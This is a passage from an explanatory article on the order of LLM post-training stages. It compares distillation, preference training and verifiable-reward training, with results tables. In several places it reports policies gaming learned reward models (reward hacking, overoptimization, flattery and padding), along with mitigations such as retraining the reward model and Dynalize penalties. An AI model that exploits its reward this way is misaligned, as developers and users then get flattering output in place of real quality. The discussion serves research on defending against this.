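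In the team's tests, 52 steps of distillation raised the chat score on hard prompts from 71.5 to 85.5 and on creative writing from 40.6 to 71.0. Preference training took 160 steps to reach 80.7 on hard prompts and 71.2 on creative writing. These step counts exclude the training that produced the chat teacher, which itself included preference training.

Distillation can also go on too long. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that a student performed best at its task well before it had finished matching its teacher. The best distilled checkpoint, at step 50, was also the best starting point for later training with verifiable rewards. After 260 steps of that training, models that began with distillation scored 38.5% to 43.1%, while those that began with ordinary fine-tuning scored 33.4% to 36.8%. Earlier training can therefore affect how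 much the policy gains from a durable reward.

Another way to avoid choosing an order is to train separate copies of a model on different tasks and merge their parameters. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) describes this and joint training on all tasks as the two approaches typically used for leading models.

### Retraining the reward model between rounds

A developer can also make a fragile reward more durable by updating it. In each round of iterated preference training, the developer collects new comparisons of the current policy's answers, trains a new reward model on them and optimizes the policy again. The new reward model is therefore trained on the kind of answers the policy now produces, including any that exploited the previous one.

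*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, mostly using reward models of 70 million parameters. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled comparisons for 1,000 prompts. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed and became negative beyond a KL of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the gold reward stayed positive even at high KL when every round started from the original fine-tuned policy, whichever way the team combined the data.

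Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Much of the advantage probably came from having more data, because training on a fixed-size sample from all rounds was only slightly better than training on the latest comparisons alone. Averaging the scores of all the reward models did no better than using the newest one.

The gains shrank from round to round and leveled off after about three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth. Gao and colleagues' untested formula had predicted that the peak would rise in proportion to the number of rounds. The experiment doesn't match the formula's assumptions exactly, but the shrinking gains suggest that retraining won't keep a reward usable indefinitely.

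The choice of starting policy has a direct bearing on order:

| Starting policy for each round | Result |
|---|---|
| The original fine-tuned policy | Most robust, but each round repeats the optimization from the beginning |
| The previous round's final policy | Overoptimized again in round two; average gold reward never rose above zero in rounds three and four |
| A blend of the previous round's starting and final policies | Improved steadily on average, but couldn't rescue badly overoptimized runs |

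A policy trained far past its peak is hard to repair with more preference training, even against a better reward model. One reason is that long optimization makes its outputs less varied, so later rounds have fewer differences to learn from. If a fragile reward comes first, the developer has to stop training on it before the damage is severe.

A developer can also update the reward during a run. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) introduces Dynalize, in which a judge subtracts points for exploits that have appeared so far in training while the reward model still scores quality. Dynalize outperformed training on the reward model alone.

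### Order matters without fragile rewards

Published recipes differ in many ways at once, so controlled experiments are more informative about order. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on math, science, logic and other puzzles, using 5,000 problems with checkable answers for each.

| Training | Math | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One subject only | 82.8% | 38.3% | 88.1% |
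| Math, then science | 83.3% | 40.8% | – |
| Science, then math | 77.8% | 25.4% | – |
| Logic, then math, then science | 84.0% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Science, then math, then logic | 78.2% | 27.0% | 63.8% |
| All three mixed | 80.4% | 40.0% | 95.4% |

Training on science and then math gave worse results in both subjects than the reverse order, though neither reward was a learned model that the policy could exploit. With three subjects, the two sequences differed by 13 points on average, and training on all the subjects mixed together beat both. Some of the change in science scores is probably due to answer format, since early in training the model scored only about 10% on the four-choice science questions, well below the 25% expected from guessing. An order can fail because one task interferes with another, so a bad result from putting preference training first or last doesn't by itself show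 that the preference reward broke down.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared a rule-based checker with a preference reward model, using the same base policy (Qwen3-4B-Base), optimizer and number of prompts. Training on chat prompts with the reward model raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 71.6% to 79.2%, almost as much as training on math with the checker, which raised it to 79.8%. The chat training also raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 61.2, while the math training raised it to 29.9.

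This supports the Nvidia team's finding that preference training can prepare a model for reasoning tasks. It also means early preference training may leave less for the durable reward to add. But the runs lasted only 60 rounds of updates, and chat scores were still improving with more prompts and steps. The reward model had apparently not broken down yet, so the experiment is more useful for judging transfer between tasks than for deciding where in the training order to put a reward that is about to fail.

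### The case for and against fragile rewards last

| Recipe | Place of preference training | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Last 400 steps | Longer use led to reward hacking |
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | First, about 800 steps | Shorter, better reasoning for the later stages |
| *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | Middle, about 30 steps | Less interference between skills |
| *What Broke & Why* | Between imitation and outcome rewards | Each stage prepares the model for the next |

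Only DeepSeek's reason is about fragility, and it concerns how long the stage runs more than when it runs. The other reasons can favor either early or late preference training. Early training helps the stages that follow if the model's answers are too long to finish. If later stages would erase the gains from preference training, running it late protects them. Interference between stages depends on the particular rewards, and Nvidia reversed the order of two stages when a new reward model changed which one did the damage.

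Whether a later stage can repair damage from an earlier one depends on what the later stage measures. In Nvidia's first recipe, instruction-following scores fell 20.8 points during preference training and rose 37.8 in the next stage, which tested instruction following directly. A later math stage would not have penalized flattery or padding outside math answers, so those habits could have remained in the final model. Putting a fragile reward first is therefore safest when later rewards cover the qualities it is likely to harm.

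Putting it last is safer when they don't, as long as the developer has an outside evaluation for the final checkpoints. If the last stage fails, the developer can return to the previous stage's checkpoint and loses little training. For R1, repeating the part with preference rewards would take 400 steps. If DeepSeek had used those rewards at the start and discovered the problem at the end, it might have had to repeat both reinforcement learning stages and the fine-tuning between them.
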